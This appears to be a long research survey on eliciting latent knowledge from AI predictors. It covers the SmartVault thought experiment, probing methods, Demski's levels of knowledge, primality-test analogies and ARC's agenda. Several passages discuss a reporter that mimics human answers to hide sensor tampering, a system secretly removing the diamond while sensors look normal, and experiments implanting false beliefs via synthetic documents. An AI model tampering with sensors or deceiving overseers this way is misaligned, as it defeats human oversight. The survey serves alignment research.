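| The model understands how people use the words | It can predict what they would say about diamonds in many imagined situations |
| The thing matters to the task the model trained on | Forecasting the video well often requires knowing where the diamond is |
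| Something inside the model tracks the thing, and this improves the model's performance | Part of the predictor varies with the diamond's location, and its forecasts are better as a result |
| The same internal feature helps in this particular case | The forecast of the glints is more accurate than it would be if the diamond had stayed |

The last three rows link knowledge to how well the model does its training task. This excludes the hard drive on the go-kart, but it leaves a gap like the one in the ship example. Suppose the thief puts a screen in front of the camera and comes back for the diamond an hour later. By then nothing behind the screen affects the video, so the predictor does not need to track the diamond. If some part of the predictor happens to register the later theft anyway, the list does not determine whether the predictor knows about it. Christiano and colleagues state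 that the features are not necessary conditions for knowledge. They also allow that a case might have all seven and one could still argue that the model did not really know.

The list is therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. One case like the glass copy is enough to show that a method fails, but proving that a method never fails would require a definition that covers every model and every question, much as Turing needed a general definition for his proof.

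### Narrow elicitation and its boundary

Christiano and colleagues also restrict the questions to what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter only has to answer questions that already make sense to people, and only when the answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. It doesn't have to explain new concepts. They make the separate claim that this may be enough for safety.

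One of their cases involves an AI system that describes the world as constantly changing fields, while people think in terms of solid objects that last. Someone asks whether a chair is the one he was sitting on a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the system ought to answer "yes", even though its description of the world has no lasting chair in it. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, the system would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

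Now suppose someone replaces the chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. People can disagree about whether it is still the same chair, and narrow elicitation does not require an answer. But the claim that nothing has happened to the chair is still false. Christiano and colleagues can leave the question of identity open because they care more about why the chair looks the same.

The same approach distinguishes two cases involving a man called Bob. In the first, Alice asks him for a random number and he says "seven" because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. People have no explanation for the choice beyond chance, so "it was random" is an acceptable explanation. In the second, she asks him for the capital of France and a machine in his hollowed-out brain makes him say "Paris". It is wrong to explain this by saying he learned it at school, because people do have a view about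 how Bob comes to give that answer, and here the view is false.

The hardest of these cases involves a system that knows viruses cause flu, questioned by people who think the cause is miasma, or bad air. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus spread among them, Christiano and colleagues would like the system to say that miasma was present, because people use "miasma" to explain why illnesses cluster and the virus really did cause the cluster. If someone poisoned the guests, the preferred answer is that there was no miasma, because the pattern only happens to resemble an infection. Someone else could reasonably insist that miasma doesn't exist and that the answer is "no" both times. Christiano and colleagues would never treat a case about miasma as a convincing counterexample, because people's idea of miasma is not detailed enough to make the answer unambiguous. They regard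 the choice of answer as a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

A question therefore falls inside the boundary to the extent that people have a good enough model of its subject, so the boundary depends on the people asking as well as on the AI system. It also moves as people learn more. For example, a question about flu that was unclear in 1800 has a definite answer now.

### Doing without one correct account of beliefs

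Two attempts to make the problem more precise respond to Quine's worry in different ways. In "Towards formalizing universality" (2019), Christiano asked when a question-answering system A would know at least as much as a computation C. He tried to avoid having to say what C really believes by requiring A to be at least as well informed as C on every reasonable account of C's beliefs. Roughly, once we have heard A's answer, learning what C believes on any of those accounts should give us no reason to change our minds.

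This would deal with the camera case without settling Quine's question. If one reasonable account of the predictor includes the belief that someone has tampered with the camera, A has to take that belief into account, even if another reasonable account leaves it out.

But a lot depends on what counts as "reasonable". With an elaborate enough codebook, we could read an encyclopedia into the atoms of a rock. A should not have to match that knowledge, because it all came from the codebook. To exclude such accounts, we need a way to tell how much of a belief comes from the computation and how much from the interpreter. Steiner's point about the map raised the same difficulty. Universality requires a boundary around the acceptable answers instead of a single answer. This requirement is easier to meet, but nobody can apply it exactly until the boundary is precisely defined.

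### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask under what conditions two models with different concepts must still have a concept in common. They start from the kind of indeterminacy that Quine made famous, in which models make identical predictions but have very different internal structures. They also note that concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word is likely to refer to. Different neural networks also often develop similar internal representations.

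Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, meaning one that they do not observe directly. Call Alice's Λᴬ and Bob's Λᴮ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** each latent variable accounts for everything that connects the observations, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

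Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy means that she could work out her variable's value from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

For example, suppose two newspapers print the score of the same match, and each adds a weather forecast for its own city. The forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the match. The score is a natural latent because we can learn it from either paper, and once we know it, reading one paper doesn't help us predict the other. Say Alice's variable is the score, and Bob's is the score plus the first city's forecast. Bob's variable also accounts for the connection between the papers, and Alice can read the score off it. If they swapped variables,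 Alice could not recover the forecast from Bob's.

The proof is short. Anything that each paper reveals on its own is information they share. By mediation, all shared information passes through Bob's variable, so his variable determines Alice's. Conversely, if Alice's variable is a function of any variable Bob could choose, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, because he could choose the whole of either one. X₁, for example, trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. If the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's variable still leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

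This shows that, under the theorem's assumptions, agreement on predictions can force agreement on a concept. But its application to the SmartVault is limited, because a predictor that understands things people do not will make different forecasts and can agree with them on only some observations. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by letting Alice and Bob disagree about observables outside X₁ and X₂.

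Redundancy is a more serious obstacle. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two camera images, and tampering can produce exactly the same images as a real diamond. Then we cannot determine from either image whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is not a natural latent over the images. It might be a natural latent over other variables, such as separate pieces of the stone, but both models would then have to represent those pieces and predict the same behavior for them. Some sets of observations have no natural latent. Even where the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, it does not provide a quick way to find it.

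### Why consistency is not enough

If a model has beliefs about the world, they should mostly be consistent with each other, so perhaps we could find them by searching for consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues describe a check of this kind for the SmartVault. The predictor has learned that a certain pattern of memory access often precedes tampering. When the pattern occurs, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defense of the diamond a 1% chance. People see nothing significant in the pattern and would give each a 1% chance.

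The diamond nonetheless appears safe about half the time. A person trying to explain this would assign a probability of about 25% to tampering, about 25% to a successful defense, and almost zero to both happening together. The two events would therefore be negatively correlated in the human simulator's answers, although the predictor treats them as independent. A training method could penalize that correlation, but a bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, look for such correlations and adjust the answers to hide them.

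A method for language models called contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looked for consistent answers inside the model without using any human labels. For each yes-or-no question they wrote one version with the answer "yes", x⁺, and one with the answer "no", x⁻. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe gave each version a probability p of being true, and training minimized

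[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The left-hand term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalizes the probe for setting both to one half.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in "Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery" (2023) that things other than knowledge also satisfy these conditions. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether the text ends with the word "banana", a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms exactly zero, where h is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. When Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probe tended to sort the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were favorable. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often predicted Alice's opinion.

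The models in those experiments are now old, but the proof does not depend on the model. Stronger consistency conditions would help rule out the "banana" feature, since whether one text contains the word has no sensible logical relation to whether others do. They would help less with Alice's opinions. If those form a coherent picture of the world, they will pass any test that checks only for coherence, as will the human simulator's answers.

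### How deeply models hold a belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024), combine coherence with three other standards. To count as representing a belief, an internal state should usually be accurate where we would expect the model to be right, it should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. The banana feature fails on accuracy. Something that tracks Alice's opinion may be accurate while Alice is right about most things, and only cases where she is wrong would expose it. An internal state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser extent, so the proposal fits the idea that belief comes in degrees.

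In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, thought logging, which means keeping a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and so on. He uses these terms in a generalized sense, so researchers can proceed without agreeing on whether machines have beliefs as humans do. The proposal still assumes there is something to record. A probe can test only the statements a researcher thinks to ask about, and finding a concept such as "bridge" inside a model does not identify the claim that the bridge is closed.

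In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested belief by trying to make language models believe 24 false claims of four classes. Some were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two classes were plausible false claims about events before and after the model's training data ended. In most tests, they implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta.

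They compared three methods of implanting a claim. The first put the claim in the model's prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The second edited the parts of the network associated with the fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model further on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

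If a model believes that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the belief should affect more than its answers to questions about cakes. Slocum and colleagues asked models for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery and an estimate of the bakery's maintenance costs. Models given the claim in their prompt and models trained on the documents both tended to use it, though egregious claims often did not carry over to practical tasks. The edited models did poorly on these tests.

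The researchers told both the prompted models and the document-trained models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Using probes, the researchers found that many of the claims implanted by document training looked much like genuine knowledge inside the model. It was easier to make the models give up claims that contradicted basic facts about the world, and the probes could distinguish those claims from genuine knowledge.

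*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate case. The researchers trained a model on about 200 to 500 documents for each false fact, with the fact present in the prompt, and compared it with 25 models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The model trained with their method believed the false facts more firmly than the original model did when prompted with them, but it still abandoned them when challenged over several turns. The models trained on 10,000 documents were more resistant to these challenges.

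These results fit the view that belief is a matter of degree better than the view that it is a single hidden fact, which each test detects more or less well. The methods differ in how far a claim spreads through a model's reasoning and how well it holds up under argument, and a claim can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage. The experiment gives no reason to treat one response rather than the other as what the model really believed. Dennett's view handles this case easily because it allows two descriptions of the model that each predict part of its behavior.

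If a model uses a claim in every relevant task, defends it under pressure and represents it the way it represents other things it knows, there is little room to dispute that it believes the claim, even if belief is a matter of degree. A person can be clearly bald although "bald" has no exact boundary. But the experiments may make belief look more clear-cut than it is. Slocum and colleagues had a language model judge which version of the facts each response agreed with, and they discarded responses that were too ambiguous to classify. They also left out refusals when scoring claims about recent events, and the original model refused about half of those questions.

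None of these experiments tests Quine's more radical claim. The researchers asked about cakes, golf and gravity in English and assumed that the words in the answers had their usual meanings, so they measured belief under an assumed translation. The breaker's worst case in ELK is a predictor whose variables have no simple counterpart in human language. Questioning a model in English cannot show that its internal variables have only one acceptable translation.

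## If a model's knowledge is well defined, is extracting it intractable?

Suppose that the SmartVault's predictor knows whether the diamond is in the room, and that everyone agrees on what this means. Somebody still has to train a reporter that gives the right answer. That could take little computation, a lot, or more than is available, and the amount depends a good deal on the agreed definition of knowledge.

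### The limit on computation

Christiano and colleagues compare a solution to ELK with an "unaligned benchmark", the model a developer would get by training for performance alone. The solution has to add the ability to answer questions while keeping the cost of training about the same, and the finished model must run in similar time and do its original task about as well. They impose these limits because they expect that if systems like the SmartVault work well, someone will have a strong incentive to deploy them even if they are dangerous. A safe version that costs far more would not remove that incentive.

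The limit decides one round of the builder and breaker game. The builder proposes using AI assistants to speed up science until people understand whatever the predictor understands. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. People could then label cases that would once have fooled them, and the human simulator would start to score worse. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, may acquire knowledge with far fewer resources than experiments and arguments require. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Within the benchmark's budget, people would then understand less than the predictor, and the reporter could mislead them about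 whatever they had not yet learned.

This counterexample depends entirely on limited computation. Without that limit, the builder could keep the assistants working until people caught up with the predictor, and ELK would become the question of whether people could ever understand what the predictor understands and connect it to their own concepts. And if automated science turned out to need only a little more computation than gradient descent, a reporter would just save computation on research that people could do anyway.

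### What it costs to translate

Christiano and colleagues also looked for a training penalty that would favor the direct translator over the human simulator for being simpler. The human simulator must contain a model of how a person reasons, whereas the direct translator needs only the rules that turn the predictor's variables into human concepts. With a small predictor, the translator may well be simpler. But as predictors grow, the model of the person stays the same size, while the translation rules may get longer. If the predictor describes the world as fields instead of solid objects, a rule for counting the people in a room could be very long.

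A penalty on running time has a similar weakness, because an honest answer may require looking at a great many of the predictor's variables if it has 10^13 of them. The translator does have the advantage that it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The human simulator has to compute what a person would conclude, and exact inference in a Bayes net is NP-hard in general. But this advantage matters only if the training questions are hard enough to make the simulator slow, and neither reporter could answer some of the hardest questions, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would make the penalty work.

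In 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that if a method must handle every case, and in some cases the correct translation takes arbitrarily much computation, then ELK is intractable by assumption. A solution would therefore have to include an argument that correct translations can't take that much computation. Demski explored how such an argument might go under three definitions of knowledge, which he called levels of difficulty.

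### Demski's three levels

Level 3, the most demanding, counts the predictor as knowing anything we could infer, even if only probabilistically, from a complete record of its computation. If the predictor has worked out how a long line of dominoes stands, we could also infer from the record how they will fall, so the reporter has to work that out even if the predictor never did. Demski does not consider this dangerous, since nobody is worse off if the reporter tells people more than the predictor knew. But there is no limit to how much simulation the reporter might have to do.

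Level 2 counts something as knowledge only if a slightly altered version of the system could report it. Demski's example is a book that describes a very fast sorting algorithm. Its owner can look up the algorithm when a program needs it, and so, for practical purposes, knows how to sort that fast. An encrypted copy may contain all the same information, but someone without the key can't use it.

To make this precise, Demski imagines a program that reads the record of the predictor's computation and outputs two bits. One bit states whether the program can tell if some fact X holds in this situation. If it can, the other bit gives the answer, which must be correct. The predictor has "L-knowledge" of X in a given situation if some such program answers there and satisfies

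K + log T < L,

where K is the program's length, T is its running time and L is a limit that we choose. If the logarithm is to base 2, doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A 1,000-bit program that runs for a billion steps has a total cost of about 1,030.

The definition would not work without the option of declining to answer. If the program only had to be right about today's situation, one that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" would qualify, and the predictor would count as knowing everything. If it had to answer correctly in every situation, a single case in which the predictor did not know the answer would mean that it never knew X. Even with the option, a program can meet the definition trivially by recognizing one particular situation, answering there and declining everywhere else, although it has to be longer to contain a description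 of that situation. The definition can also be too strict, since it gives no credit to a translation that is right 95% of the time.

A low L guarantees that a short, fast translator exists, but not that anyone can find it. There are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, so nobody could try them all, however fast each one runs. The search would also need a way to recognize the right program, and people can check a program's answers only on questions they can answer themselves.

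Demski's main worry is that a system might use a fact in its plans without having L-knowledge of it. In one of his examples, the SmartVault secretly launches itself into space with the diamond while every sensor shows that all is well. He conjectures, without proof, that if a plan importantly depends on a fact, the system has L-knowledge of that fact for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that revealed all L-knowledge at low L would also reveal the knowledge behind such a plan.

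Level 1 requires the predictor to know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but makes exactly the predictions a chemist would. A small change would get the chemist's answers out of him, so he might count as knowing some chemistry at level 2, but he doesn't know that he knows it. Demski argues that a deceiver, by contrast, must know that it could have told the truth. If the system already has this access to the honest answer, the translator might take little computation to find as well as to run. But a level 1 reporter could miss anything the system knows without being aware that it knows it. Demski did not know how to formalize this level.

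### Can a translator be much more complex than its predictor?

In the discussion that followed, Christiano agreed that the translator can become arbitrarily complex, but not that ELK must therefore be intractable. If the translator always needed 0.1% as much computation as the predictor, it would become enormous as predictors grew but stay well within the limit. The translator would exceed the limit only if it could become arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor.

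He hoped that his definition of knowledge would prevent this. A model knows X, in this sense, when it behaves differently depending on X and does better in training as a result. The model must then already use whatever carries the information about X in its computation. So the reporter might need no more than the complexity of that part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the complexity of the human's own model.

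Level 3 allows no such bound, because simulating the dominoes could take far longer than the predictor ever ran. Whether ELK is tractable therefore depends on what "know" means, so the definition has to come first. Another participant suggested accepting any method that a computer could carry out in principle, much as people call an algorithm for exact inference in Bayes nets a solution even though the problem is NP-hard. That would answer Demski's objection by dropping the limit on computation.

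Christiano conceded that his definition was imprecise and called this the main way in which ELK is not well defined. He thought that people proposing methods could ignore the problem for now, because the existing counterexamples involve models that obviously know the answer. He added that the imprecision is a bigger problem for anyone trying to prove ELK impossible, because impossibility arguments very often rely on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows the answer.

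### A fact the predictor depends on but cannot detect

The hope for a bound assumes that something inside the predictor carries the fact we want to know. In December 2022 Christiano described how this could fail, using a test for prime numbers. A number n passes the Fermat test for some smaller number a if dividing aⁿ by n leaves remainder a, which mathematicians write as

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n).

Repeated squaring makes this quick to check even when n is very large. Every prime passes for every a. Nearly all composite numbers (those with smaller factors) fail for many values of a, so testing a few random values will usually identify them.

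A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and each of these divides 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

So if a shares no factor with 561, a^560 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore by 561. Multiplying by a gives a^561 ≡ a, so 561 passes the test. It also passes when a shares a factor with 561. A prime such as 563 passes for a simpler reason. Its only prime factor is itself, so p − 1 equals n − 1 without any coincidence.

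There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers. A model that learned from random examples could use the Fermat test as its whole concept of "prime" and almost never make a mistake. But suppose someone uses the model to search for a prime above 100 that is a multiple of 11. No such prime exists, so the model should reject every candidate, but it will accept 561, which is a Carmichael number.

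In the SmartVault, a forecast that looks good corresponds to a number that passes the test, a safe diamond to a prime, and tampering to a Carmichael number. If tampering is easier than protecting the diamond, a search for good-looking forecasts may find tampering even though nothing in the predictor distinguishes tampering from protection.

One reader objected that this would be a lack of ability and not a failure of alignment, because an AI system can hardly tamper by a method it doesn't know about. Christiano answered that the system can run the test on Carmichael numbers and so predict that they will look prime. Such predictions are all a search needs, since it can try actions until the predictor forecasts a good result, whatever the reason for the forecast.

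A better test does distinguish 561 from a prime. Take a = 2. We know that 2^560 ≡ 1, so we halve the exponent and look at the remainder again:

2^560 ≡ 1, 2^280 ≡ 1, 2^140 ≡ 67 (mod 561).

Each number in this line is the square of the next, so 67 is a square root of 1, and we can check that 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. If n is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and n − 1, because n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) for any square root x, and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors. 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is not prime. The equation 66 × 68 = 8 × 561 also gives us the factors 33 and 17, since 66 is a multiple of 33 and 68 is a multiple of 17.

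This is the Miller–Rabin test, which dates from the 1970s. It takes little more computation than the Fermat test, so it was always possible to tell the two kinds of number apart efficiently. But people had the Fermat test long before they knew how to do this, and Christiano saw no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into the Miller–Rabin test automatically. A training process might likewise find the Fermat test but never the better one.

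### Is there always an efficient test?

ARC hoped to prove that a better test always exists. It conjectured that if two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same output, some efficient procedure can determine which one produced it on a given input. ARC also hoped to show that tampering always involves a different mechanism from keeping the diamond safe.

Christiano explained "mechanism" in terms of why an output occurs as often as it does. The Fermat test passes for roughly one in ln n random numbers of about the size of n. He knew of no way to explain this frequency without first explaining how common primes are, so it seems fair to say that the test usually passes because the number is prime. A counterexample to the conjecture would need an intermediate fact like primality, but one that no efficient procedure could check.

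He had no such counterexample. A calculation can depend on a structure without revealing it, though it would be odd for a hidden fact to affect a model's output without leaving any detectable trace. For example, suppose we want to know whether we can give each of 50 workers a different one of 50 jobs. We make a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, put a random number wherever the worker can do the job, and put 0 everywhere else. The table's determinant, a single number computed from it, will almost certainly be nonzero if a full assignment exists, and it is always zero if none does. A nonzero determinant shows that an assignment exists but not who gets which job. There are also fast methods for finding the assignment, so this is not a counterexample.

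Christiano guessed about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering. Such a claim would apply to every possible circuit and have consequences for number theory and much else, so his failure to find a counterexample did not reassure him much. Counterexamples are also hard to look for until somebody defines "distinct mechanisms", and people might adjust the definition to exclude any apparent counterexample.

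If the conjecture is false, rewarding honest answers may be useless, because gradient descent cannot learn a distinction that no efficient network can make. Understanding the model would not help either, for the same reason. Developers would need some further fact about tampering, or sensors so robust that tampering with them was harder than doing the job properly.

Another reader asked whether people would still be asking for something coherent if neither they nor the AI system could tell good mechanisms from bad ones. The primality example suggests that they could be. The number 561 would be composite even if nobody had ever found a fast test for primality, so the lack of an efficient test doesn't show that a question is ill-posed.

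We might instead say that a predictor with no way to distinguish tampering from safety doesn't know about the tampering, so there is nothing to elicit and ELK has not failed. Under ARC's criteria, this case probably wouldn't count as a clear failure. Christiano warned against relying on this argument while "knowledge" remains so vague, because people could dismiss any failure they didn't understand by saying the model didn't know. Even if we didn't call it an ELK failure, the system would still have carried out competent plans that took control away from people.

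### Formal results on reading a network

Interpretability researchers often look for circuits, small parts of a network that are responsible for a particular behavior. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard these searches are, because researchers were designing quick methods without knowing the complexity of the problems those methods were meant to solve. Circuit discovery can be stated precisely as an optimization problem, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites their work for the conclusion that the problem is intractable "in its naive form".

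A simple construction shows how this hardness can arise. Artificial neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", so we can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. Suppose we then want the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that gives the same output on every input. If no input satisfies the formula, the output is always 0, so we can delete every connection without changing it. If some input does satisfy it, at least one connection has to stay. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore tell us whether a formula can be satisfied, a problem that Cook and Levin proved NP-hard. Finding a circuit within ten times the smallest size is no easier, because when the smallest circuit has no connections, a circuit within ten times its size can't have any either.

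Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) report a more general result of this kind in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*. They proved that understanding circuits remains hard even without many of the practical obstacles researchers face, and that the task is inapproximable, meaning that finding an approximate solution is also hard.

A program's workings may also be hard to recover because someone has scrambled its code, which cryptographers call obfuscation. Obfuscation cannot hide everything about every program. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) cites a proof by Barak and colleagues that some functions have a property we can efficiently recover from any program that computes the function, but not from its inputs and outputs alone. Indistinguishability obfuscation gives a weaker guarantee. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer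 can tell which one was obfuscated.

Even this weaker guarantee could matter for ELK. Suppose two predictors make identical forecasts, but only one does so by tracking the diamond. If knowledge depends on how a predictor reaches its forecasts, only that one knows where the diamond is. After obfuscation, nobody with limited computation could tell which one it was, even though the question would have a definite answer.

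### Do trained networks resemble the hard cases?

Someone has to build these hard cases deliberately. The network above is hard to analyze because we put a difficult formula into it, and an obfuscated program is hard to read because someone scrambled it. There is no obvious reason to expect gradient descent to do either, so the proofs don't establish how hard it is to read the networks people train in practice.

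Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find the smallest circuit in every possible network. An efficient method with a worst-case guarantee therefore has to rely on something about how the network was produced, or accept a circuit that may not be the smallest.

Christiano took a similar view when a reader pointed out that an efficient test might exist for every model even if there were no efficient way to find it from the model. He agreed that no procedure could find the test for every model, since someone could hand us an obfuscated one. But he thought gradient descent should be able to find the key to a scrambled program about as easily as it finds the program. He therefore wanted a procedure that receives the model along with advice that is no harder to learn than the model was. The Fermat test was a difficult case for this hope too, because he didn't know what advice would turn it into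 a reliable primality test.

In practice, researchers do find circuits in trained networks, for example by removing connections one at a time and keeping those that matter. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews reasons to be cautious about the results. One method found markedly different circuits for the same behavior when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Common measures of how well a circuit matches the network depend on details of the evaluation. Some explanations fit the data used to find them but fail on other data.

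This instability has two possible causes. There may be a single best circuit that the quick methods miss, in which case a longer search would help. Or many different circuits may explain the behavior equally well, so "the circuit responsible" is not well defined and a longer search would only find more of them. Researchers could check which is true of a very small network by searching it exhaustively.

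### Could unlimited computation solve ELK?

If the amount of computation were the only difficulty, we should be able to write a program that solves ELK given unlimited computing power. In May 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post, asked whether brute force would work. Under the proposal, people would write down the human model of physics exactly, and a computer would then prove that the predictor's model reduces to the human one under normal conditions, just as general relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics when gravity is weak and speeds are low. The proof would show which parts of the predictor correspond to which human concepts, including the diamond.

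The contributor suggests that the predictor might mix detailed variables with very general ones, use several models of physics at once, or rely on rules of thumb instead of laws. These obstacles might only make the search longer. A more serious difficulty is that the proposal assumes there is one best correspondence. The contributor argues that if several were equally good, human physics would not be grounded in anything.

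The human simulator is a reason to doubt this. After a theft the camera does not show, it reports that the diamond is on the pedestal and that nobody has moved it, which fits the law that diamonds stay put unless something moves them. A program that accepted every correspondence that is consistent with human physics would therefore accept both reporters.

We could add a rule for choosing between them, but preferring the simpler one may favor the human simulator when the predictor is very large. Logicians know a general form of this problem. Given a consistent set of sentences and enough objects, we can usually assign meanings to the words so that every sentence is true. More computing power makes these accidental interpretations easier to find, so it could make the problem worse.

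Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful that people could recognize the right correspondence. They imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but if we could watch the simulation run, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, and the right correspondence might then seem obvious. They do not regard this as a solution, because they did not have a description of how people would recognize the right correspondence for any predictor. They would accept such a description even if nobody would have time to carry out the procedure.

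Unlimited science might get around this, because people could keep using their own concepts as they learned more. The right answer would be whatever they concluded once they understood everything the predictor understood. But the best model of the world may not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond", and people would still have to work out how to connect that model to the things they care about. So far, nobody has written a program for ELK that passes the unlimited-computation test. As with Poe and chess, this could mean only that nobody has had the right idea. But people cannot yet write the rule for recognizing a correct translation, and faster computers would not supply it.

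### Where ARC stood in 2026

When the ELK report came out in 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then developed a plan based on explanations. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides this plan into formalizing what an explanation is, finding specific enough explanations for a model's important behaviors, and checking whether a particular instance of a behavior happened because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the formalizing and the checking within six months, and considered finding the explanations the main technical risk.

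This was supposed to let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) detect anomalies by mechanism. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as distinguishing forecasts in which the diamond actually stays in the vault from forecasts in which someone tampers with the cameras. The method would only have to detect that a good-looking forecast had come about in an unusual way, without fully translating the predictor into human terms.

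By 2026 this work was mostly on hold. Winer's account of the Alignment Research Center's research includes anomaly detection only as optional. Many of his colleagues remain hopeful, but they have no well-defined conjecture to prove. The work therefore stalled at least as much for lack of a definition as for lack of computing power.

ARC now focuses on estimating a model's behavior from its weights. Its central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any type of network, such an estimate can be at least as good as one made by running the network on sample inputs, on average over random networks of that type.

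Winer illustrates the approach with a question about whole numbers. Give each number below 2^30 a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, then estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates an average of 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and uses the checked numbers only to correct their own contribution, so its estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. This estimate may be very bad if the starting assumption is wrong. ARC hopes that the error will then have some structural reason, which someone could supply to the estimator as advice.

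In the full plan, ARC would use the structure it recorded during training to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to reduce that estimate. They could do this without any examples of the model behaving catastrophically.

This plan requires a definition of catastrophe, or more generally of good and bad outcomes, but not of knowledge. The definition of outcomes has to distinguish a safe diamond from a convincing picture of one, so part of the original difficulty comes back. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to align a model to, and he expects it to be years before ARC can test techniques for doing so.

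## Do "the human's true values" pick out anything definite?

ARC's plan still needs a definition of a good outcome. A common proposal is that an outcome is good if it fits people's true values, and value learning aims at those values. The word "true" matters because people often want things they later regret, so a system that gave them whatever they wanted at each moment would not always help them.

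Researchers have mainly considered four definitions. Someone's true values might be what she chooses, what she says she wants, or what she would want if she knew all the facts and had thought about them carefully. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the fourth, which is what humanity as a whole would want after a similar process of learning and reflection.

### What a person chooses

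In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered someone who chooses between gambles. They proved that if her choices obey a few consistency rules, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that she always picks the gamble with the highest average utility. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Yudkowsky has pointed out that we use this mathematics to deduce what people want from what they decide, not the other way around. Anyone who obeyed the rules would have definite values in this sense.

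Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed how easily people break them. They paired bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

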